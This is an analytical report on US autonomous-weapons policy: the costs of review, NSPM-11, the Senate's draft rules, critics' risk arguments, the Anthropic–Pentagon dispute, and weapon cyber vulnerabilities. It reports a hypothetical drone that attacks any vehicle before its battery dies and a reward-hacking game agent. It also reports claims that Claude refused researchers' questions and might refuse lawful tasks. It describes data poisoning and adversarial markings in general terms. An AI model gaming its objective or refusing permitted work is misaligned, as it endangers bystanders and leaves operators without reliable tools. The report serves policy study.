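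Field commanders must also use the weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval. Suppose the Navy puts the same drone on a crewed patrol boat to intercept uncrewed attack boats, while a sailor watches and can call off each attack. This version would be exempt from senior review, but a commander would need specific approval before sending those drones inland to search for guns.

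### How much a review has to catch

Reviews take time, and the earlier calculation also shows how much harm they must prevent to justify the delay. Suppose a unit flies 1,000 guided drones a month and the reviews delay the guidance software by two months. At the Ukrainian hit rates, the unit loses 1,200 hits. If one unintended engagement does ten times the harm that one hit prevents, the reviews must prevent at least 120 unintended engagements over the drone's service life.

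Removing scattered errors from a drone that already makes few of them is unlikely to justify the delay that reviews cause, but catching a fault shared by many drones can. If an enemy's change to the target file would send 10,000 attacks astray, the delay is worthwhile even if reviews reduce the chance of that happening by only 1.2 percentage points.

But that calculation assumes that the unit keeps flying through 10,000 wrong strikes. If the unit noticed the pattern and grounded the drones after 100 of them, even a review that was certain to find the fault would not justify the two months. Good monitoring after fielding can therefore partly replace review beforehand. The directive also requires monitoring, though the Government Accountability Office's survey gives some reason to doubt that it always happens.

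Supporters of review would add that a strike on a full bus may do far more than ten times the harm that one hit prevents. If it does 100 times the harm, the reviews need to prevent only 12 unintended engagements to justify the delay, and catching the fault before those first 100 strikes would easily do so. Judging by these invented numbers, review seems most valuable for weapons that fly in large numbers near civilians, with few people watching where they strike.

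### What the June memorandum changed

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that it works. The memorandum covers everything from office software to weapons and has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under assurance, they must make AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and test it rigorously. The White House did not rank the pillars, so an official who wants to shorten the drone's trial and a tester who wants to extend it can both cite the memorandum.

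The definitions are more useful because they give testers something to measure. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied conditions, including ones the system was not designed for. A drone that finds guns on a clear day may be reliable, but it is robust only if it can also find them despite smoke and spoofing.

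Steerability means the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This definition comes closest to the problem of goal-directed misbehaviour, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is that a system can do harm by pursuing the objective it was given. The drone that learned to attack any vehicle before its battery ran out was doing this, so it could pass a test of steerability and still burn the farmer's lorry.

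Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A jammed drone does not meet this definition while it is in the air, unless corrective action can include reprogramming the rest of the fleet afterwards. The memorandum does not specify how quickly the correction must come, an important omission for a weapon that flies for ten minutes.

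Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company and no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract cannot restrain a hostile intelligence service, so agencies will have to rely on other means against adversaries.

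The clause also complicates the response to a fault. If a drone maker finds that someone has corrupted its target file, it cannot ground the whole fleet at once, because the clause bars it from keeping a remote command to do so. It has to tell the department, which then has to act. The restriction makes sense, since a hacker inside the company could use the same command to ground the fleet in the middle of a battle. But it also means the safety case depends partly on how quickly the government acts.

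The two deadlines in the memorandum that matter most for autonomous weapons fell a month apart. The update to DoDD 3000.09 was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and officials must review the directive every year from then on. Standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national-security AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October, so the new rules were due before the methods testers would use to apply them. Officials may classify some of these methods, so outsiders may never see them all.

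No published revision of the directive was known by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without making it public. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without releasing the new text, and the newest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Some trade pages confuse the update that Trump ordered with the earlier directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and was approved by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence.

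It is hard to predict whether an update would tighten or loosen the review. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and does not mention senior review. In July, Just Security published an argument for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them, which would leave most of the directive in place. Annual revision could help the rules keep up with the technology, but a programme that takes five years might have to satisfy five versions of them, which could weaken one of the arguments for having rules at all.

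### Secret reviews and waivers

Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether the rules and reviews work, because officials conduct the reviews in private and can waive them. The directive indeed does not require the department to publish approvals, refusals or waivers, so someone who reads that a new drone has reached a combat unit cannot tell from the directive whether it passed senior review, was exempt or got a waiver.

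Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a report on which decoys fooled the drone would be very useful to the army building them. That justifies withholding the findings, but it doesn't explain why the department could not publish a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers. An enemy would learn little from the count, and the public could see whether the reviewers ever refuse anything.

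In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive senior review. The waiver covers only the requirement for approval and the section that lists what the officials must verify. The directive also requires realistic testing, cyber security and legal review in other sections, which this waiver does not cover. A drone with a waiver should therefore still have test results and a lawyer's opinion, but not the signatures of three senior officials who had considered them.

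Those signatures are worth having because they let officials refuse a weapon, which a test report alone can't do. However, the directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. NSPM-11 has stricter rules for contractors than the directive has for weapons. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and an exception can last no longer than a year. The head of the agency must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

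Congress required the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to DoDD 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 added regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires notice of waivers. If Hegseth has revised the directive without announcing it, the committees should know. The public still depends on members of Congress to ask good questions and disclose what they can.

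Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, and the directive is department policy, not statute. In principle, the board may therefore be able to waive even the testing rules that the directive's own waiver leaves in force. There is no public sign that it has done so for a weapon. But the possibility weakens the claim that every weapon will meet the directive's requirements, and it gives supporters of review a strong reason to want those requirements written into law.

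### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law. The provision is in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The draft's summary lists standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository for incident reports. If the provision became law, only Congress could repeal it, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite or cancel a directive.

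In the draft, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

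The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains it in more detail. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to send adequate monitoring data to their controllers and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, from a separate bill, to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

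Jamming also complicates the requirement for termination. If an operator must be able to stop the drone at any moment, the search mode becomes illegal wherever the enemy can cut the link, even though it exists largely for those places. If the law requires only an abort button that works while the link is up, the provision changes little. The directive avoids this problem by allowing the weapon to end its own attack when it cannot stay within its limits. Congress would have to decide whether a timer in the drone's software counts as a "method for termination".

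The record-keeping rule would help with the problem of the burning lorry. With a log of what the drone saw and why it chose its target, investigators could begin to tell a bad position from a corrupted file or a badly trained preference. But a loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, and a jammed one can't transmit its log before impact. Unless designers fit a recorder that survives the explosion, the records will be least complete for flights that nobody was monitoring.

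The incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable, because a drone that locks on to a lorry and then breaks off reveals a fault without hurting anyone. Over time, these records would give planners a better estimate of how often such weapons go wrong. The draft would also make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, though in the same year the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

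The House included an incident programme in its own bill, which it narrowly passed on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the programme would track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation. Since both chambers asked for some central record of AI incidents, that idea may have a better chance than the rest of the Senate's framework.

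The Senate never debated its committee's draft. A vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, and by mid-November staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders expected to release the final package within days, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The final text was not public on 4 December, so it was not yet known what would happen to the provisions on autonomous weapons.

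The bills expire if Congress does not pass a final version before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. Even if the negotiators drop the codified review this year, he will be well placed to put it into the next bill.

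## The critics' case that risk analysis is neglected

Those who argue for speed and those who argue for review both assume that someone has worked out, at least roughly, how dangerous an autonomous weapon is. Critics doubt that anyone has done this properly. They say that there is no public estimate of how often these weapons will fail, that planners have barely studied what happens when many fail together, and that official policy does not treat goal-directed misbehaviour as a separate problem. They also say that defence officials gain more from fielding a weapon than from holding it back, and that armed forces keep no shared record of what goes wrong.

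### How often will they fail?

Much of this case goes back to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumed that an autonomous weapon could work lawfully most of the time and asked what would happen when it didn't. He thought planners should distrust any confident estimate of how often it would fail.

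His main example is the space shuttle. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Columbia was lost fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers' estimate was closer.

If engineers and managers disagreed that widely about the small attack drone, they would also disagree about whether to fly it. Guidance stops being worthwhile at about 0.6 extra unintended engagements per 100 drones if one such engagement does 100 times the harm that a hit prevents. Engineers who expected one extra in 100 would therefore ground the drone, while managers who expected one in 100,000 would fly it.

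People who are not used to small probabilities can underestimate a risk even when the figure they are given is accurate. Suppose tests show that a weapon has a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it encounters them. Scharre cites the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as finding that the Patriot air-defence system had millions of potential encounters with friendly forces. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, three million encounters would produce 300 attacks on the weapon's own side.

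Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, was more pessimistic. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argued that complex new technologies will bring accidents and sabotage, and that "we cannot reliably estimate the resulting risks". If he is right, it seems unfair to fault the Pentagon, as the critics do, for not publishing a reliable estimate. Officials could still publish a range, along with the tests behind it and the reasons it is so wide. They could also estimate how much damage a failure would do, which is often easier than estimating its likelihood.

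### When every copy has the same fault

Scharre calls this the weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before a person could correct it. That harm depends on the warhead, the number of shots the weapon carries, how fast and how far it can attack, and how long the operator takes to intervene.

He shows how much these factors matter by comparing four weapons that hunt enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical, and assuming the same targeting error in each. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar its operator already knows or suspects is there, so it has little chance of finding a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. Its operator can stop launching more of them after a mistake, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone that needed a person's approval for each target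 would probably waste one missile before the operator noticed the error. Without that approval step, the same drone could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

Because autonomous weapons of the same type can share a fault, planners have to add up the damage that all those in use at the time could do. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. He therefore thinks a fleet of autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than human-controlled weapons even if each autonomous weapon fails less often.

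An enemy could exploit the same uniformity. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a white paper for military planners published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) warned that someone who can seize one drone or automated gun may be able to seize them all. He added that people far from the weapon may take longer to notice an intrusion and may not be able to reach an off switch.

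Buying from several suppliers would weaken this argument, because a coding error in one company's tracker may not exist in another's. But drones from different companies can still share a chip, a software library or a set of training images. A planner would need to know what the drones share before assuming that their faults are independent. The planner would also have more products to test.

### Misbehaviour without a fault or an enemy

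Scharre treats any behaviour that departs from the operator's intentions as a loss of control, whether the cause is a hacker, a software bug or a change in the weather. Like the Pentagon's definition of failure, his definition includes a weapon that pursues the wrong goal but does not single out that problem.

Eckersley was concerned about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by acting and receiving a score. Such software is prone to specification gaming, which he called "reward hacking", meaning that it scores well in ways its designers did not intend. In one experiment, software playing a Road Runner video game learned to kill its own character at the end of the first level because it could score more there than on the second. Eckersley thought armed forces should not deploy reinforcement learning until researchers had made significant breakthroughs in making it predictable.

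Encryption and bug fixes would not have stopped the game-playing software from taking shortcuts, so there is a case for treating this problem separately. However, the complaint applies more to some weapons than to others. There is little room for such shortcuts in terminal guidance that follows a shape the pilot has marked, but much more in a drone that searches a wood, chooses among vehicles and decides when to give up.

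### Rewards for fielding, and lessons nobody collects

Scharre thought the gap between NASA's engineers and managers was too consistent to be chance, and that something in the organisation was either distorting the managers' judgement or keeping bad news from them. He also worried that autonomous weapons would seem to need less care than nuclear ones, because people associate automation with precision. Even nuclear weapons have not always received that care. In 2007 an American B-52 flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were aboard.

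Supporters of speed complain, conversely, that reviewers have reasons to be too cautious. Both complaints could be right about different people, since a programme manager with a deadline faces different pressures from a safety reviewer who must sign off. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum puts more pressure on the reviewer. But evidence from a shuttle programme applies only indirectly to a drone programme. A comparison of weapons offices' risk estimates before fielding with what happened afterwards would be stronger evidence.

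The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows that an organisation can reduce its losses by taking accidents seriously. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It set up SUBSAFE after losing the USS Thresher in 1963, and by 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubted that this discipline would spread to every unit and country with autonomous weapons. A submarine force is small and closely supervised, whereas cheap drones go to thousands of operators who expect to lose them.

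Danzig also wanted rival countries to agree on reporting systems, since one country's accident can quickly become another's problem. A shared record would be hard to negotiate, because a country that reports a failure also reveals a weakness to its opponents. The narrower incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would help American testers, but they would not learn from it about a fault that China or Russia had already discovered in a similar weapon.

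### What the critics ask for

The critics agree more about what is missing than about what to do.

| | Main worry | Human control | Limits on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Many identical weapons failing together | A person approves targets wherever communications allow | International norms; some room for uncrewed vehicles to defend themselves |
| Eckersley | Software that enemies can fool or hack, and accidental escalation | Approving a computer's suggestions is not enough | Keep machine learning out of target selection and fire control for now |
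| CNAS (Danzig) | Accidents and sabotage that cross borders | "Little and declining benefit" | Norms, treaties, shared controls and joint plans for accidents |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Wars that are easier to start | Soldiers present on the same battlefield | A ban on using the weapons without people; ideally, a ban on firing without a human decision |

Scharre and Danzig disagree most sharply about how much human operators reduce the risk. Scharre regards a human operator as a natural fail-safe, and he expected capable armed forces to keep short-range, jam-resistant links to someone in a nearby vehicle. Danzig expected human oversight to help less as systems became faster and harder to understand. Experience in Ukraine partly supports both. Jammers often cut cheap drones off in the last few hundred metres, so not every force has the links Scharre expected. But pilots have mostly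 responded by marking the target before the link fails, which Scharre counts as semi-autonomous operation. He questioned whether attacking forces would need much more autonomy than that.

Eckersley advised directing military AI towards logistics, repairs and cyber defence. He also wanted governments to publish safety research, even though rivals would read it. He reasoned that the United States would be worse off in peacetime if Russian autonomous weapons reacted unpredictably to situations missing from their training data. This argument seems persuasive for methods that prevent accidents, but less so for a method that also makes a Russian drone harder to fool.

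In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that governments will start more wars if autonomous weapons mean fewer of their own soldiers die, even if the weapons work as intended and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. Better software would make this worse by letting machines replace more soldiers. They consider a full ban ideal but think the time to discuss one has largely passed, so they propose that autonomous weapons should fight only where their own side also has a meaningful human presence.

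That rule would permit some weapons that Eckersley would forbid. A drone that hunts guns by itself might comply if infantry were fighting in the same area, even if nobody approved its target. The rule is meant to keep war politically difficult, and it would not necessarily prevent mistakes like the burning lorry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues address such mistakes mainly by calling for openness, including detailed public reports on what the weapons can do and how they perform, and independent observers in command centres. They warn that without these measures, leaders may overestimate the weapons, and war crimes may be easier to hide from leaders and the public.

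### Senator Gallego's question about bases

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after President Trump signed NSPM-11. He asked whether anyone had studied how a quick rewrite of the directive might endanger American troops, and wrote that the 90-day deadline raised "serious questions" about that (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He did not ask for a ban, and he praised the existing directive for limiting where weapons operate and for requiring them to resist manipulation.

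Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory. The United States depends on other governments for bases and permission to fly over their land. He argued that an accident could lead a government to restrict or withdraw these rights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one.

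Suppose an autonomous gun protects an American airfield in an allied country. An enemy feeds the gun's radar false signals that make a civilian light aircraft look like an incoming drone, and the gun shoots it down. The host government may then close the undamaged runway to American aircraft because its citizens are angry. Proving that the signals were false might not help much, since voters could reasonably object to a weapon that an enemy can fool so easily.

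A planner who took this seriously would have to include the lost airfield, as well as the people killed, in the estimate of harm. The probability of the incident would depend on what the enemy stood to gain. Ordinary tests could miss the danger. A trial that measures how many incoming drones the gun stops under jamming tests whether an enemy can defeat the gun, but not whether an enemy can turn a working gun on the wrong target.

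Gallego's letter gives no example of an adversary trying this, so it is better evidence of a gap worth checking than of an existing plot. An attacker would also have reasons to hold back, since using the method once might reveal it, and an enemy preparing for war might prefer to save it for the first day of fighting. Still, a successful attack could do the United States damage far exceeding the weapon's value, and assessing the idea would take few resources.

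The senator asked five other questions, with answers due by 26 June:

- how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including from software that only recommends targets;
- how the department balances rapid adoption against manipulation designed to kill friendly troops or civilians;
- what safeguards protect civilians in host countries;
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often;
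- who works on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for this.

The question about recommendations probably goes beyond the directive. But an airstrike on the wrong coordinates can kill a soldier even if a person approved the computer's suggestion.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which supplied the Pentagon, also raised an objection about reliability. The department began using Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose AI models, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In January 2026 the department asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes", Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused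 to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

*Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media opinion column that gives both sides' reasons, reports Anthropic's argument that the most advanced current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. This argument is about current technology, so it could in principle stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's position carries some weight because it knows its own product well, but it is still a supplier's judgement, and the public cannot check it against a published error rate for targeting.

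The department answered that the government decides which lawful uses the military needs. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The concern is practical as well as constitutional, because a commander who has built an operation around software needs it to work, and soldiers could die if it refuses a lawful task partway through the operation.

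Government lawyers offered evidence that this might happen. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Another firm's account, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that, after deployment, the company could manipulate the version of Claude it had built for government use.

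Anthropic feared that an unreliable model would attack something it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to do something it should. A planner has to count both risks, as with the drone that can either finish its attack or break off. Showing that a use is lawful doesn't rule out either one, because a weapon can be lawful to use and still hit the wrong lorry. The Pentagon could fairly point out that its own tests and reviews exist to catch such errors, and that a supplier's veto would be an additional check. How reassuring that is depends on how rigorously officials apply the reviews and how often they waive them.

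Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and the company challenged both decisions. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the decisions unlawful, finding that it rested on "a desire to make a public example" of the company, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law in this case did not require malicious intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that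 it did, just as the law in the San Francisco case did.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the judges to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He described the company's restrictions more broadly, as ruling out battlefield management and weapons development. The Pentagon had nonetheless used Claude to support operations against Iran after its talks with Anthropic collapsed.

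Neither case required the judges to decide whether Claude can safely choose targets, so the rulings do little to settle that question. The answer may also matter less for small drones than the publicity suggests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that these drones run much smaller models because weight and battery power are limited. Anthropic's warning applies more directly to a general-purpose model that directs many weapons from a headquarters than to a $100 module that tracks a tank in a camera image.

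### Secrecy and the missing comparison

The Pentagon may have done much of the analysis that critics want and classified it. It would have good reason to, since a study of how to turn a gun against civilians would also serve as instructions for doing so. The lack of a published estimate is therefore weak evidence that no estimate exists.

But secrecy does not show that the analysis exists either, and the doubts about monitoring in the Government Accountability Office's small survey are discouraging. Members of Congress with the right clearances could read a classified estimate and publicly confirm that it exists. Gallego's question about bases could be answered the same way, because a "yes" would reveal very little. Classified analysis would do less to address the complaint about incentives, since the only officials who see it might be those who want to field the weapon.

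Another objection is that the critics seldom count the harm done by weapons without autonomy. Scharre acknowledges that people cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and sometimes commit atrocities deliberately, but his main comparison is between autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones with a working link to an operator. When jamming cuts that link, the alternative may be a manual drone that crashes short of its target, or an artillery barrage across a whole wood. An autonomous drone could be worse than a semi-autonomous one with a working link and still kill fewer bystanders than either of these.

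This objection is strongest against critics who worry about scattered mistakes. It is weaker against the fear of a shared fault, because a weapon that performs better on average could still cause one disaster large enough to lose a campaign. It barely affects the argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who already assume that the weapons are no worse for civilians. To answer them, a supporter would have to show that autonomous weapons prevent wars, or at least do not make them more common.

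The balance also depends on a country's situation. A country at peace loses little by following Eckersley's advice to keep machine learning away from targeting, because it can wait for better methods, but Ukraine would lose a great deal. Scharre accepts that a country whose existence is under threat may "quite logically" take larger operational risks. His argument for caution is stronger for a country such as the United States that is choosing weapons before a war and still has time to test them.

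## How likely is an adversary to get into an autonomous weapon?

Nobody has published an estimate of how often an enemy would succeed in breaking into an autonomous weapon. Planners can start with the Pentagon's tests of its other weapons. Testers broke into many of them and found that serious weaknesses were common, but the tests are much weaker evidence of whether an enemy could reach those weaknesses in a war and control the weapon.

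### The ways in

A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone could enter it or take data out of it. Even a small attack drone has several. It receives orders by radio, satellite signals through its navigation receiver, and images through its camera. Technicians connect it to other equipment to repair and update it. Several companies supply its chips, code and target images before it reaches the unit.

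Keeping a weapon off the internet closes only some routes of attack. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) notes that a USB device or a compact disc could carry an attack to a weapon with no network connection. Radio and radar receivers are also possible ways in.

| Route | What the enemy needs | Weapons at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A helper at a supplier, or a way into its network | All those with the altered part or file |
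| Maintenance and updates | Access to the equipment that services the weapon | One unit's stock, or the fleet if the update comes from a central source |
| Radio link | A transmitter within range during the flight | Usually one or a few at a time |
| Training data | Misleading examples in the material the software learns from | All those running the trained software |
| Deception of sensors | Objects or signals where the weapon will meet them | Those that pass by |

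An enemy may be able to corrupt training data without entering any network. Eckersley describes "data poisoning", in which someone creates examples that make learning software less accurate. If a drone's developers train it on footage from the front, an enemy who knows this could stage some of the scenes filmed there.

An adversary can deceive the finished software just as indirectly. An "adversarial example" is an object with markings that cause image-recognition software to misclassify it, often without looking odd to a person. In one demonstration that Eckersley cites, software classified a turtle with such markings as a rifle. In principle, similar markings could make the drone mistake a lorry for a gun, or a gun for something harmless. The demonstration is evidence about image recognition in general, not about any weapon in service. Markings that work in a laboratory might fail at long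 range or in smoke, and they would probably be harder to design against a drone that also uses infrared.

Eckersley wrote that these attacks are very easy for someone who can inspect the software, and still fairly efficient for someone who can't. This is a problem for drones, which the enemy regularly recovers. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered a computer and software from a Russian drone, and Russian engineers can presumably learn as much from Ukrainian ones. A drone that fails to explode may therefore help the enemy mislead many later ones.

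### What autonomy removes and what it adds

A remotely flown drone depends on its radio link throughout the flight. An enemy can jam the link and, if the encryption is poor, may be able to send false orders over it. A drone that needs no orders after launch can operate without the link, so autonomy removes one of the most exposed points of attack.

An autonomous drone has to carry software that does the operator's work. It needs a model to recognise targets, data to train the model, and rules for when to attack, and an enemy can tamper with any of them. An attack through a radio link requires a transmitter near the battlefield while the drone is in the air, whereas an attack on the software can begin months earlier in another country. A successful software attack may also affect every drone in the fleet.

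Many designs still use a radio link when one is available, so they don't get the full security benefit of operating without it. The drone with the search mode still sends video and accepts marked targets whenever its radio works, so its designers have added new ways for an adversary to get in without removing the old one. They could make it refuse all orders after launch, but then the operator could not call it off.

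Autonomy also removes a person who might notice that something is wrong. How much this matters depends on how good operators are at noticing, and they did poorly in several American tests that GAO reviewed. In one, the testers worked inside a weapon system for several weeks without anyone detecting them. In another, nobody noticed them even though they were deliberately "noisy". One team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

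A drone pilot has an easier job than those operators because he only has to see that the drone is flying towards a farmhouse instead of a gun, rather than spot an intruder in a computer log. Operators may therefore be poor at detecting intrusion but fairly good at detecting its effects, at least while they have a picture to look at. The drone loses that protection when it flies without an operator watching.

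### What the testers found

GAO concluded that nearly all the major American weapons programmes that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had cyber weaknesses that could compromise a mission. Its auditors read reports of cyber tests on selected weapons from those years and interviewed test organisations and officials from nine major programmes.

Many of the break-ins needed little skill. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

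Programmes had also left known weaknesses in place. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the testers exploited the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not implemented it, which they blamed on a contractor's error.

The results are an imperfect guide to autonomous weapons. GAO chose the nine programmes to cover different services and types of weapon, so they are not a representative sample, and it did not report separately on autonomous weapons. The tests also took place during development, when a programme could still fix a fault before the weapon was fielded.

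Programme officials also objected that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testers and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy has more time. One team had 41 hours with a system, while a determined country could spend months or years on it. The testers also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill, and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. The tests probably understated what a capable state could find, but a state would first have to get the access that the testers were given.

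The tests also provide more evidence about disabling weapons than about redirecting them. Just scanning some systems caused parts of them to shut down, and testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after a scan. Making a drone attack a particular lorry would require a much better understanding of the drone's software. An enemy who got into a fleet might therefore find it easiest to keep the drones on the ground. This would cause no unintended engagements, but the side relying on the drones could still lose a battle as a result.

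Even if most weapons have serious flaws, an enemy may be able to take over only a few of them. Suppose 90 per cent of weapon types have a serious flaw, an enemy can reach the flaw in a tenth of those, and he keeps his access until the war in half of the types he reaches. He could then attack 4.5 per cent of weapon types through their software. If he knew enough to redirect the weapon in only a fifth of those cases, he could redirect less than 1 per cent of weapon types. The 90 per cent figure is roughly in line with GAO's finding, but the other assumptions are invented because there is no public evidence good enough to estimate them.

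### Whether the defences have improved

The Pentagon began to take the problem more seriously around 2014, and issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides on it in the next four years. But when the auditors returned to the subject in 2021, they found that three of five programmes had awarded contracts with no cyber security requirements.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) published the newest results in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning roughly that they could withstand the attacks they were likely to face. Four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. In the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed.

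Twelve systems are too few to be sure that the increase from 30 to 50 per cent reflects real progress. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, at least six of 12 would pass by chance in about one year in eight. The office also assesses different systems each year, and survivability covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking.

DOT&E runs a separate programme of cyber assessments, with more than 70 events in fiscal 2025. Many of them used red teams, which are groups of friendly hackers who imitate an enemy. These teams are finding it harder to get into American networks and to stay there. Improved defences may explain this, but the red teams may also have fallen behind the attackers they imitate, in which case a foreign intelligence service might not be finding it any harder. In 2019 DOT&E warned of a "widening gap" between its red teams and hostile states, and its review of fiscal 2022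 said that shortages of staff and resources still limited the teams' ability to portray "nation-state adversaries". The latest report again asks for more resources for them.

The newest report also describes a risk similar to that of a shared fault. By moving to cloud computing, forces have concentrated the risks of several missions on the same infrastructure, so a weakness in one place can do more damage elsewhere. An autonomous drone may be safe from this in flight, but it is more exposed before takeoff if its target files, maps and updates all come from the same servers.

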